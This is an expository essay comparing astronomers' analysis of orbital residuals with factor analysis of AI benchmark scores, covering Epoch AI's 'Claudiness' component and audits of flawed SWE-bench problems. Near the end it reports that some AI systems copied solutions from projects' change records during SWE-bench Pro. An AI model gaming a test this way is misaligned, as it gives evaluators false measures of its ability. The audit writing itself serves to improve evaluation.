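In 1894 Asaph Hall, of the US Naval Observatory, tried changing Newton's law so that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ, where n is very slightly more than 2. A short calculation gives the effect on an orbit.

Let u be 1/r and let φ be the planet's angle around the Sun. For a force that varies as 1/rⁿ, the equation of the orbit is

d²u/dφ² + u = (k/h²) × uⁿ⁻²

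where k sets the strength of gravity and h is a constant that depends on how fast the planet sweeps out area. On a circular orbit, u keeps a constant value, u₀. On a slightly elliptical orbit it is u₀ + x, where x is a small variation. Putting this into the equation and keeping only the terms proportional to x gives

d²x/dφ² = −(3 − n) × x

This is the equation of a regular oscillation. The planet returns to perihelion after turning through 2π/√(3 − n) radians. If n is exactly 2, the angle is 2π, a full circle, and the perihelion stays where it is. If n is 2 + δ, where δ is tiny, the angle is approximately 2π + πδ, so the perihelion advances by πδ in each orbit.

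Hall's exponent was 2.00000016, so δ is 0.00000016 and the advance is about 5.03 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.104 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. (Its orbit is noticeably elliptical, and allowing for that raises the result by about 1%.)

Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's extra advance, so the test had to come from another body, such as the Moon. The formula does not include the size of the orbit or the mass of the central body, so the Moon's closest point to the Earth should also advance by an extra 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. The Moon completes about 1,337 orbits in a century, which makes the total 139 arcseconds. Astronomers knew the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out, and according to Sheehan and Misch, they recognised the conflict almost at once.

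Hall's idea also conflicted with Gauss's law. Under an inverse-square force, the total gravitational pull through a sphere around the Sun is the same whatever the sphere's size, because its area grows exactly as fast as the force weakens. Any other exponent breaks this rule, and *Long-Range Models of Modified Gravity and Their Agreement with Solar System* (2009) gives this as a reason why the idea had little appeal.

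Other theorists borrowed formulas from electricity that make the force depend on how fast bodies move. *On the origin of the anomalous precession of Mercury's perihelion* lists one formula that accounted for 14.1 arcseconds per century and another that accounted for 28. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a law that gave the full observed advance. So by the time Einstein solved the problem, matching Mercury's observed advance was not enough to establish a theory.

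### Einstein's calculation

Einstein wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's perihelion, but the draft theory he had by 1913 did not. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs the calculation he made that year with his friend Michele Besso. Einstein and Besso first got 1,821 arcseconds per century, because they used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large and the formula squared it. Without that mistake, the draft theory gives 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed. Einstein said nothing about the result in public and kept working on the draft theory for another two years.

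He presented the successful calculation to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915. In general relativity, mass changes the geometry of space and time, and planets move through that geometry without any separate force acting on them. For a planet orbiting the Sun, this leads to an equation very similar to Newton's:

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + (3GM/c²) × u²

G is the constant of gravitation, M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. The last term is new. Treating the orbit as a small oscillation again gives

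d²x/dφ² = −(1 − 6GMu₀/c²) × x

The quantity 6GMu₀/c² takes the place of Hall's δ, and the perihelion advances by π times that quantity per orbit. For an ellipse with average distance a and eccentricity e, u₀ is 1/(a(1 − e²)) to the accuracy needed here. The result is

advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 57.91 million kilometres and its eccentricity is 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Einstein compared this with an observed value of 45 ± 5 arcseconds.

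At Mercury's distance, 6GMu₀/c² is 0.00000016, the same as Hall's δ. But Hall's correction is the same for every orbit, while Einstein's shrinks as the central mass gets smaller or the orbit gets larger. With the Earth's mass in place of the Sun's, the formula gives the Moon an extra advance of 0.06 arcseconds per century. The Sun's relativistic effect on the Moon's orbit adds about 2 arcseconds per century, and the total is far below the 139 that Hall's correction gives.

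The planets were less useful for deciding between the two laws in 1915. The table gives the extra advance in arcseconds per century, with the observed figures from Einstein's paper.

| Planet | Hall's law | General relativity | Observed excess, as Einstein gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 | 45 ± 5 |
| Earth | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Mars | 6 | 1 | 9 |

Taken at face value, the figures for the Earth and Mars fit Hall's law better than general relativity. Einstein argued that they deserved little weight because the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate. For the Earth, the measured effect was smaller than its uncertainty. Later observations agreed with relativity's predictions of 3.84 arcseconds for the Earth and 8.62 for Venus, whereas Hall's law would have given about 10 and 17.

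Einstein did not adjust any constant to fit Mercury. Astronomers already knew GM from the planets' distances and periods and agreed on Mercury's a and e, and physicists had measured the speed of light. If the formula had given 30 or 60 arcseconds, he could only have changed the theory itself. This counts in relativity's favour in a Bayesian comparison, because a law with an adjustable exponent could have fitted many other values equally well.

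But Einstein knew the answer he was looking for. Janssen and Renn report that he listed the draft theory's result of 18 arcseconds for Mercury among his reasons for giving it up. Mercury's orbit therefore influenced which theory he chose, although he did not use it to set any number in that theory. Because of this influence, the theory's predictions about other phenomena are especially valuable as evidence.

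The same paper predicted that the Sun would bend a ray of starlight grazing its edge by 1.7 arcseconds, twice the value Einstein had calculated earlier. The bending depends on the same GM/c² as Mercury's advance, so he could not adjust it separately. Astronomers needed a total eclipse to see stars that close to the Sun, as they had when searching for Vulcan. The Lick Observatory had already converted one of its Vulcan cameras to measure the bending, but clouds spoiled its attempt in 1914 and its results in 1918 were inconclusive. British expeditions to Brazil and to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, confirmed Einstein's prediction at the eclipse of 29 May 1919.

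## The case that an unmeasured cause is at work

Before Le Verrier proposed a new planet, he subtracted the effects of the known planets and looked for a pattern in what was left. Statisticians can do much the same with test scores by subtracting what a general ability would predict. If the remaining errors form a pattern, the statistical model may be missing something real. Psychologists first used this method on schoolchildren, long before AI existed.

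### How a factor accounts for correlations

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling apart two nearly identical notes. Every pair of rankings was positively correlated, from 0.40 for music and telling notes apart to 0.83 for Classics and French. Spearman concluded that "there really exists a something" behind them all, which he provisionally called general intelligence.

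In his model, this general factor is the only thing the subjects have in common, so the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with two tests whose loadings are 0.9 and 0.8 and whose correlation is 0.72. For Spearman's boys, the loadings are 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for telling notes apart and 0.65 for music. Their products come close to all 15 correlations. The table shows five of these, including the worst fit.

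| Pair | Observed correlation | Product of loadings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Classics and music | 0.63 | 0.62 | +0.01 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics and notes | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| French and notes | 0.65 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one test-taker to another. It then finds a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. A component is a summary calculated from the scores, whereas a factor model treats the factor as a partial cause of them. Factor models also give each test its own error term. PCA doesn't, and Kearns points out that its components can therefore reflect the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an unusual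 answer format.

When researchers apply these methods to AI, benchmarks stand in for school subjects and AI systems for pupils. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, since the arithmetic works whether or not the systems think as people do.

### Finding a second factor in the leftovers

Spearman found that one factor was not always enough to explain the correlations. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 and two French exercises at 0.71, so if a single factor were responsible, a Latin exercise and a French one should have correlated at about 0.68. The actual average was 0.59. Spearman calculated that 26% of what the two exercises in each language had in common was specific to that language.

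To see how an analyst extracts a second factor, suppose many AI systems take two coding tests and two vision tests. The coding tests correlate with each other at 0.73, and so do the vision tests, but a coding test and a vision test correlate at only 0.55. A general factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test predicts a correlation of 0.64 for every pair. That leaves +0.09 unexplained for tests of the same kind and −0.09 for tests of different kinds. A second factor with loadings of +0.3 on coding and −0.3 on vision accounts for these differences exactly, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The negative loading means that systems high on the second factor do worse on vision tests than their general ability predicts, though they may still do well.

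Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a pattern like this among 19 systems and five benchmarks. After he removed the first component, scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) still correlated at +0.59, and scores on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval) at +0.53. Removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself, though Krakauer treats the negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs as evidence of specialisation. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so what remained of each system's scores had to add up to about zero, and doing better than predicted on one benchmark meant doing worse than predicted on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two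 positive pairs are therefore better evidence than the negative ones, although 19 systems is a small sample and the second component accounted for only about 7% of the variance.

### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI ran the same kind of analysis on the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and systems with at least eight scores. The first component carried about half the variance. The benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights, so it resembles general capability. The second component had a mixture of positive and negative weights:

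| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

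The positive weights are on agentic tasks, in which a system takes many actions to reach a goal, and the negative ones are on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as describing Claude, Anthropic's family of systems. The five highest-ranked systems on the component were all Claude systems, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The calculation used only the systems' scores, not who made them. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

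A pattern like this is the best evidence that the model is missing a cause. Under a response law like the ECI's, two systems with the same capability have the same expected score on any given benchmark. If a Claude system does better than an equally capable GPT system on agentic tests and worse on vision tests, no change to the shape of the curve can account for both differences. A wrong answer key is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because it would affect only one benchmark, and the pattern appears across several built by different teams. However, agentic tests often run AI systems inside similar supporting software, and software that suits Claude could produce part of the pattern. The natural fix is to give each system a second number. Epoch AI has acknowledged a similar limitation of the ECI, warning in a passage quoted in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that specialised systems can get low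 ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

Epoch AI suggests that the unmeasured cause is Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding. Other causes could affect several systems from one developer, since those systems often share training data and therefore any contamination or ability to recognise tests that comes from it. The ten systems at the two extremes date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

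PCA always produces a second component, even from random numbers, so Epoch AI used parallel analysis to judge whether this one was large enough to take seriously. In this method, the analyst generates random tables the same size as the real one, runs PCA on them, and keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. The comparison is necessary because unrelated scores correlate slightly by chance, and PCA concentrates those correlations in its first few components. With 20 unrelated tests, every component would carry 5% of the variance if the number of systems were unlimited, but the largest would carry about 15% if there were only 30 systems. In Epoch AI's data, the first component was well above the random level, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

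Missing scores make the borderline result harder to judge. PCA needs a complete table, but few systems have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five systems whose other scores were most similar, giving closer matches more weight. If a Claude system has no score on a vision benchmark, the most similar systems will often be other Claudes, and the filled-in score will resemble theirs. The estimate may be accurate, but it is not new evidence that Claude systems have anything in common, and PCA treats it like a measured score. A fair comparison would remove the same entries from the random tables and fill them in the same way. Epoch AI says only that its random data had the same shape as the real data. If the random tables had no gaps, the comparison favored the real second component, and the evidence for it may be weaker than borderline.

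Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 systems and ten benchmarks and found only one, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in an older group of systems: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), different kinds of test can give different results on the same benchmarks. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a factor can appear only if several benchmarks depend on it and the systems differ in it. A set of benchmarks without several agentic tests might not have revealed Claudiness.

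### Known influences that nobody subtracted

Le Verrier accounted for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus before he inferred that an unseen planet was also affecting its orbit. An evaluator likewise needs to subtract the effects of known factors, such as the size of the AI systems, before concluding that something unknown is affecting their scores.

Kearns tested how much this matters using 4,395 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. A curve based only on each system's number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine its size, accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then predicted every task score from size alone and correlated the residuals. The mean correlation between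 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component shrank by a fifth. Size, which developers had already published, therefore accounted for part of what had looked like a hidden ability.

These figures don't support Kearns's stronger claim that the dominant factor is illusory. Size explains less than half of the factor's variation, and a mean correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Some of the remaining variation may come from other known influences, such as the close relationships among many systems on the leaderboard. Kearns notes that an earlier study cut 3,862 of these systems to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

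The stronger claim rests on what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. An ordinary factor model estimates capabilities from scores alone. This one has an extra step, in which size influences the capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = weight × log(size) + error

adjusted score = (loading × capability) + error

With several capabilities, the second equation has a term for each. The adjustment to the scores replaces the straight line of an ordinary factor model with an S-curve that starts at the score a system would get by guessing. In the new model, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-curve but without size, and the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the response law had broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no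 difference. The number of hidden causes an analyst finds can therefore depend on the response law they assume.

Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted the best systems' scores on it from the other 18. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a model based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Release dates have a similar effect to size. Epoch AI warns that systems released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

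Spearman had faced the same problem with age, because older boys had had more schooling. He subtracted each boy's rank in age from his rank in examinations, so that a boy who was 20th in examinations and 22nd in age came out ahead of one who was 15th and 16th. He took the original order to measure what the boys could do at the time and the adjusted order to measure their native capacity. Similarly, larger AI systems are often more capable because they are larger, so adjusting for size also removes some real ability. An evaluator should adjust for size before looking for an unknown cause, but not when predicting how well a system will perform.

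For Claudiness, the known influence is the developer. Adding each system's developer to the statistical model would probably remove much of the pattern, but evaluators would still not know which part of Anthropic's training caused it.

### Abilities that people seldom write down

Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all AI systems share equally, because it uses only the differences between their scores. If every system lacked the same ability to the same degree, a benchmark that required it would just look harder. If no benchmark required it, the scores wouldn't reflect it at all.

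Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI systems have a whole group of weaknesses like this. Developers train the systems mostly on text, images and other records of what people do, which reveal little about the thinking behind them. People monitor their own thinking in private, and they may have a particular insight only once. By "cognitive dark matter" the researchers mean abilities that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They list six:

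- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, which means coming up with a new explanation for something
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

The name comes from cosmology, where astronomers infer unseen matter from its gravity, because galaxies would otherwise fly apart.

Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that almost none required the abilities they were looking for. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a system to work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which requires it to cooperate with customers. They used GPT-5.2 to classify the benchmarks, so the result depends partly on an AI system's judgement.

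Their other evidence concerns long tasks. If a system were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its probability of finishing a task of length t would be e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of such mistakes. The task length it completed 80% of the time would then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length it completed 50% of the time. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio of the two lengths stayed at around 0.2. The researchers estimate a ratio of 0.04 for people, which means that people who get through the early part of a long task are much more likely to finish it. They attribute this to metacognition, which lets people notice their mistakes and recover from them.

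A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the human figure combines people with different levels of skill. The less skilled tend to fail early, so those who remain are more likely to finish, even if nobody recovers from a mistake. A fairer comparison would measure the same person across many tasks, as each AI figure measures a single system.

The list of abilities is also broad enough to account for almost any surprising failure after it happens, a weakness similar to that of Seeliger's dust clouds. Mineault and colleagues asked systems from late 2025 to build an app for practising simple chess endings, and the systems often produced impossible positions. The researchers attribute this to poor metacognition, but a lack of chess knowledge or of testing would also explain it. They expected that later systems might not have the problem.

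These abilities can be measured directly, unlike Seeliger's dust. Psychologists already study them in people, and Mineault and colleagues call them "dark to the instruments of AI, not to science". They propose collecting about 500 hours of data on people's behaviour, thought processes and brain activity during tasks that use these abilities, then testing whether training on the data improves AI systems. If it made no difference, their explanation would be much less appealing.

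### Mistaking a factor for a thing

Critics of Spearman have long objected that naming a factor doesn't show that it is a cause. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this argument in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), where g stands for general intelligence. If every test in a set correlates positively with every other, it follows mathematically that there is a general factor with positive loadings on all of them. The factor's size doesn't prove much either. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. For a few dozen tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component must account for just over half the variance. Epoch AI's first component, at about half, therefore shows little more than that benchmark scores are correlated.

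Even a perfect fit to one factor wouldn't show that there was one cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson demonstrated in the 1910s. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated and equally important abilities, and each test score is the sum of a random selection of them. If one test uses 640 of the abilities and another uses 360, they will share about 230. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 640 × 360, which is 230/480, or 0.48. A single general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would give the same correlation. This holds for every pair of tests, so an analyst would find a single factor even though the scores had 1,000 separate causes.

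Positive correlations don't limit the number of causes. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist writing in Cato Unbound (2007), notes that tests can all correlate positively and still require any number of dimensions. Spearman's theory made the testable prediction that nothing systematic would be left once the general factor was removed. The prediction held for the schoolboys he tested, but Shalizi reports that it failed on larger and more varied sets of tests. Krakauer accordingly separates g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as a mental capacity that produces the pattern, which is not. A similar question is whether general capability in AI is one ability.

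This objection applies less to Claudiness than to the general factor, because positive correlations alone don't guarantee that a second component will be larger than chance would produce, or that it will separate two developers' systems. But when the first component has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones, so it will always look like a trade-off between two kinds of task. And a pattern that runs through all the Claude systems could have dozens of separate causes in their training, just as Thomson's general factor had a thousand.

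Le Verrier's planet also began as a name for a pattern in residuals, but he had predicted where to look for it. A general factor provides only a list of benchmarks and their weights, which doesn't show where to look for a cause. Claudiness is more useful because it points to Anthropic's training methods, and people with access to the company's records could look for the cause there.

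## The case that the test is at fault

Uranus and Mercury are poor precedents for an evaluator who suspects the test, because in both cases the observations turned out to be sound. But astronomers have also tried to explain discrepancies that came from their own measurements. Some of these led them to search for a planet beyond Neptune. In another case, the Moon, the Sun and Mercury seemed to speed up and slow down together because astronomers were keeping time by the Earth's rotation, which is uneven.

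### The search for Planet X

Small discrepancies remained in the motions of the outer planets after the discovery of Neptune. Percival Lowell thought that another planet, about seven times as massive as the Earth, was disturbing Uranus. He called it Planet X and died in 1916 without finding it. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, who had taken over the search at the observatory Lowell founded in Arizona, discovered Pluto near where astronomers expected Planet X to be.

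Pluto was about six times fainter than predicted and showed no disc. In 1978 astronomers discovered its moon Charon and used it to measure Pluto's mass. Batygin and colleagues put that mass at about 1/3,200 of what Lowell's calculation required, too little to have caused the residuals.

Some astronomers concluded that the real Planet X had yet to be found. Harrington (1988), in *The Location of Planet X*, tried 172,368 combinations of mass, position and velocity for an unseen planet and calculated how each would disturb Uranus and Neptune. He kept those that reduced the scatter of the residuals by at least 10%, which left none for Neptune and 183 for Uranus, about one in 940. His example of a typical good case was a planet of four Earth masses orbiting the Sun every 1,019 years at an average distance of 101 AU.

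The precise orbit given for Planet X made the evidence look better than it was. Anyone who tries 172,368 planets on noisy data will find some that fit a little better than no planet, and a 10% improvement is small. By comparison, every fitted planet in Whitmore's simulations of the Neptune problem removed more than 98% of the discrepancy. Harrington himself wrote of Planet X "if it exists at all".

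Voyager 2's 1989 flyby of Neptune showed that the planet was 0.5% less massive than astronomers had thought. Myles Standish, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recalculated the motion of Uranus with the new mass. *Hopes Fade in Hunt for Planet X* (Croswell, 1993) reports Standish's conclusion that Uranus had kept to its predicted path for 160 years and that the remaining irregularities were errors of observation. Most of the irregular positions from 1895 to 1905 came from a single telescope, and two others in use then did not show the same discrepancy. Neptune appeared to deviate because astronomers did not know its path well enough, as it had not yet completed an orbit since its discovery.

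Standish's explanation had two parts. The new mass for Neptune changed the prediction, and the evidence against the telescope gave a reason to distrust some of the observations. Only the telescope evidence corresponds to a faulty test. The new mass is more like discovering that an evaluator had used the wrong figure for a benchmark's difficulty. Batygin and colleagues credit the new mass alone with removing the irregularities, but comparing telescopes is easier for AI evaluators to copy. If a surprising score appears with one laboratory's testing software but not with two others, the software is the first thing to check.

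Harrington agreed that the new mass reduced some of the key residuals in Uranus's motion, but he did not think they disappeared entirely. He told Croswell he had never put the chance that Planet X existed above 50%. By then an infrared satellite had searched 70% of the sky without finding it.

### When the clock was wrong

Astronomers used to tell the time by the Earth's rotation, so if the Earth slowed down, their clock did too. They would then look for the Moon slightly later than they intended and find it slightly ahead of its predicted place. The size of the error depends on how fast the body moves across the sky:

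apparent error = speed × clock error

The table shows what happens if the clock is 18.2 seconds slow. It includes the Sun because the Earth's motion makes the Sun seem to move against the stars. The speeds given for Mercury and Venus are their speeds around the Sun.

| Body | Speed (arcseconds per second of time) | Apparent error (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.549 | 10.0 |
| Mercury | 0.171 | 3.1 |
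| Venus | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| Sun | 0.041 | 0.75 |

The Moon did stray from its predicted path by amounts like this. Simon Newcomb found that he could describe most of the discrepancy as a wave about 300 years long that shifted the Moon by up to 15 arcseconds either way. According to Cooper's *Variations in the Length of the Day* (1951), astronomers called this wave the "great empirical term" and included it in their tables of the Moon. The term improved the predictions but had no known cause. An unseen body might have disturbed the Moon, but it would be very unlikely to disturb the Earth, Mercury and Venus as well, each in proportion to its speed.

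Spencer Jones (1939), in *The Rotation of the Earth, and the Secular Accelerations of the Sun*, tested the clock explanation by comparing the Moon's irregularities with those of the Sun and planets. His measure, Q, should equal 1 if all the irregularities came from the clock. In earlier studies, the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter had obtained 1.25 and Spencer Jones 1.19, so the Sun and planets seemed to stray about a fifth too far. De Sitter had proposed that tidal drag on the Earth changed suddenly and by large amounts, an idea Spencer Jones called "artificial and not convincing".

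Spencer Jones suspected the observations of the Sun instead. The earlier studies had relied on the Sun's east–west position, which observers found by timing its passage through the telescope's field of view. These timings varied between observers and jumped when an observatory changed its method. The errors also affected the positions of Mercury and Venus, which astronomers worked out using the Sun's. Spencer Jones added measurements of the Sun's north–south position, which were less prone to these errors, and stopped using smoothed solar positions to correct the planets' positions.

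Without the east–west observations, Q was 1.025, with a probable error of about 0.033. Including them raised it only to 1.062, so most of the fall from 1.19 came from his other changes to the data and the method. With either value, the Sun and planets now agreed with the Moon well enough for a single faulty clock to explain the irregularities.

Quartz clocks, which keep time without reference to the Earth's rotation, later showed that the Earth runs slow in spring and fast in autumn. Cooper distinguishes this yearly variation from the irregular changes that Spencer Jones had studied. The quartz clocks therefore did not directly confirm Spencer Jones's result, though they did establish that the Earth was an imperfect clock.

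A fault in something many measurements share leaves a predictable pattern. If a time limit is too short, for example, AI systems should lose the most points on the tasks that take longest. If they lose just as many on short tasks, the time limit is not the main problem.

### Flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified

The software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems drawn from 12 open-source projects. For each one, an AI system receives a description of a fault in a program and the code from before it was fixed. The system changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests check that the fault is gone, others check that the rest of the program still works, and the changed code must pass all of them.

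OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to replace an older version that contained many unfair problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that looked sound. Progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. AI systems might have been improving more slowly or running out of solvable problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 system did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

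| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions. A programmer could fix the fault correctly, give the function another name and still fail. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three faults. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

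The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the leading system's score. Such a ceiling would make progress look slower than it was. In the formula behind the ECI, progress depends on the odds of success. If 100% is attainable, a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% increases the odds from 3.0 to 4.2. If the ceiling is 83.6%, the same rise increases the odds on the solvable problems from 8.6 to 30, which is about three and a half times as much progress on the ECI scale.

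A ceiling can also create residuals. If every score shrinks to 83.6% of what it should have been, a system that should have scored 95% loses 16 points and one that should have scored 30% loses 5. Treating the benchmark as harder can't account for both losses exactly, so the strongest systems will tend to do worse than the ECI predicts.

### Leaked answers in the same benchmark

The ceiling of 83.6% holds only if AI systems always fail the flawed problems, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of them.

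One explanation is contamination. For one of these problems, the tests require a new setting called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned from public release notes. An experienced programmer might know the same thing, so this is weaker evidence than a memorised solution would be, but it still gave the model an advantage that the test was not meant to measure.

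OpenAI also looked for memorised solutions directly. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach between turns. All three systems reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another AI system to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

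This is convincing evidence that the systems had seen some of the solutions. OpenAI goes further and concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a system saw in training. The published examples do not show how many points that exposure added. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 problems, so GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes could account for all of it, but only if earlier systems had failed the same problems. Comparing old and new systems on those 31 problems would help settle the question.

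Faulty tests and contamination can also hide each other. Suppose a system passes 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%, and 31 of those passes are on flawed problems. It has passed 369 of the other 418, or 88%. Removing the flawed problems raises its score by eight points, even though it also removes 31 passes that may have come from memory. The 88% could still be too high, because the system may have seen solutions to some of the remaining problems.

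An evaluator therefore has to repair the tests and also allow for contamination in the statistical model. The distinction matters for residuals like the one Ho and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than predicted on this benchmark. Tests that wrongly fail every system alike can't explain why one system did unusually well, but greater exposure to the answers could, and so could real skill at software engineering.

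### Successes on broken problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and AI systems' attempts at them. AI agents investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken.

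The best score is too high for all of these tasks to be impossible. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the first count leaves only 531 sound tasks and the second leaves 482.

| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks not marked broken | 531 | 482 |
| Highest score if broken tasks were impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |

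Even if the best system solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the AI agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks are not impossible, because their tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69). If the system passed all of these, at least 26 or 36 passes on broken tasks would still be unexplained.

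Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses about an unstated requirement, and the reviewers may have called some solvable tasks broken. The system may also have had access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some AI systems copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This copying differs from contamination because the systems found the answers during the test, not in their training data. Evaluators can prevent it by removing the records and rerunning the test.

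The same counts also limit how much the broken tasks can explain. Even if the best system passed every task the engineers called broken, it must have passed 338 of the other 482, or 70%. Eight months earlier, the best score was 23.3%, or about 170 passes. Even if all of those passes were among the 482, the leading system passed only 35% of them. The best success rate on apparently sound tasks therefore rose from at most 35% to at least 70%. This calculation can't separate the increase due to better programming from the increase due to copied or memorised answers.

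### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

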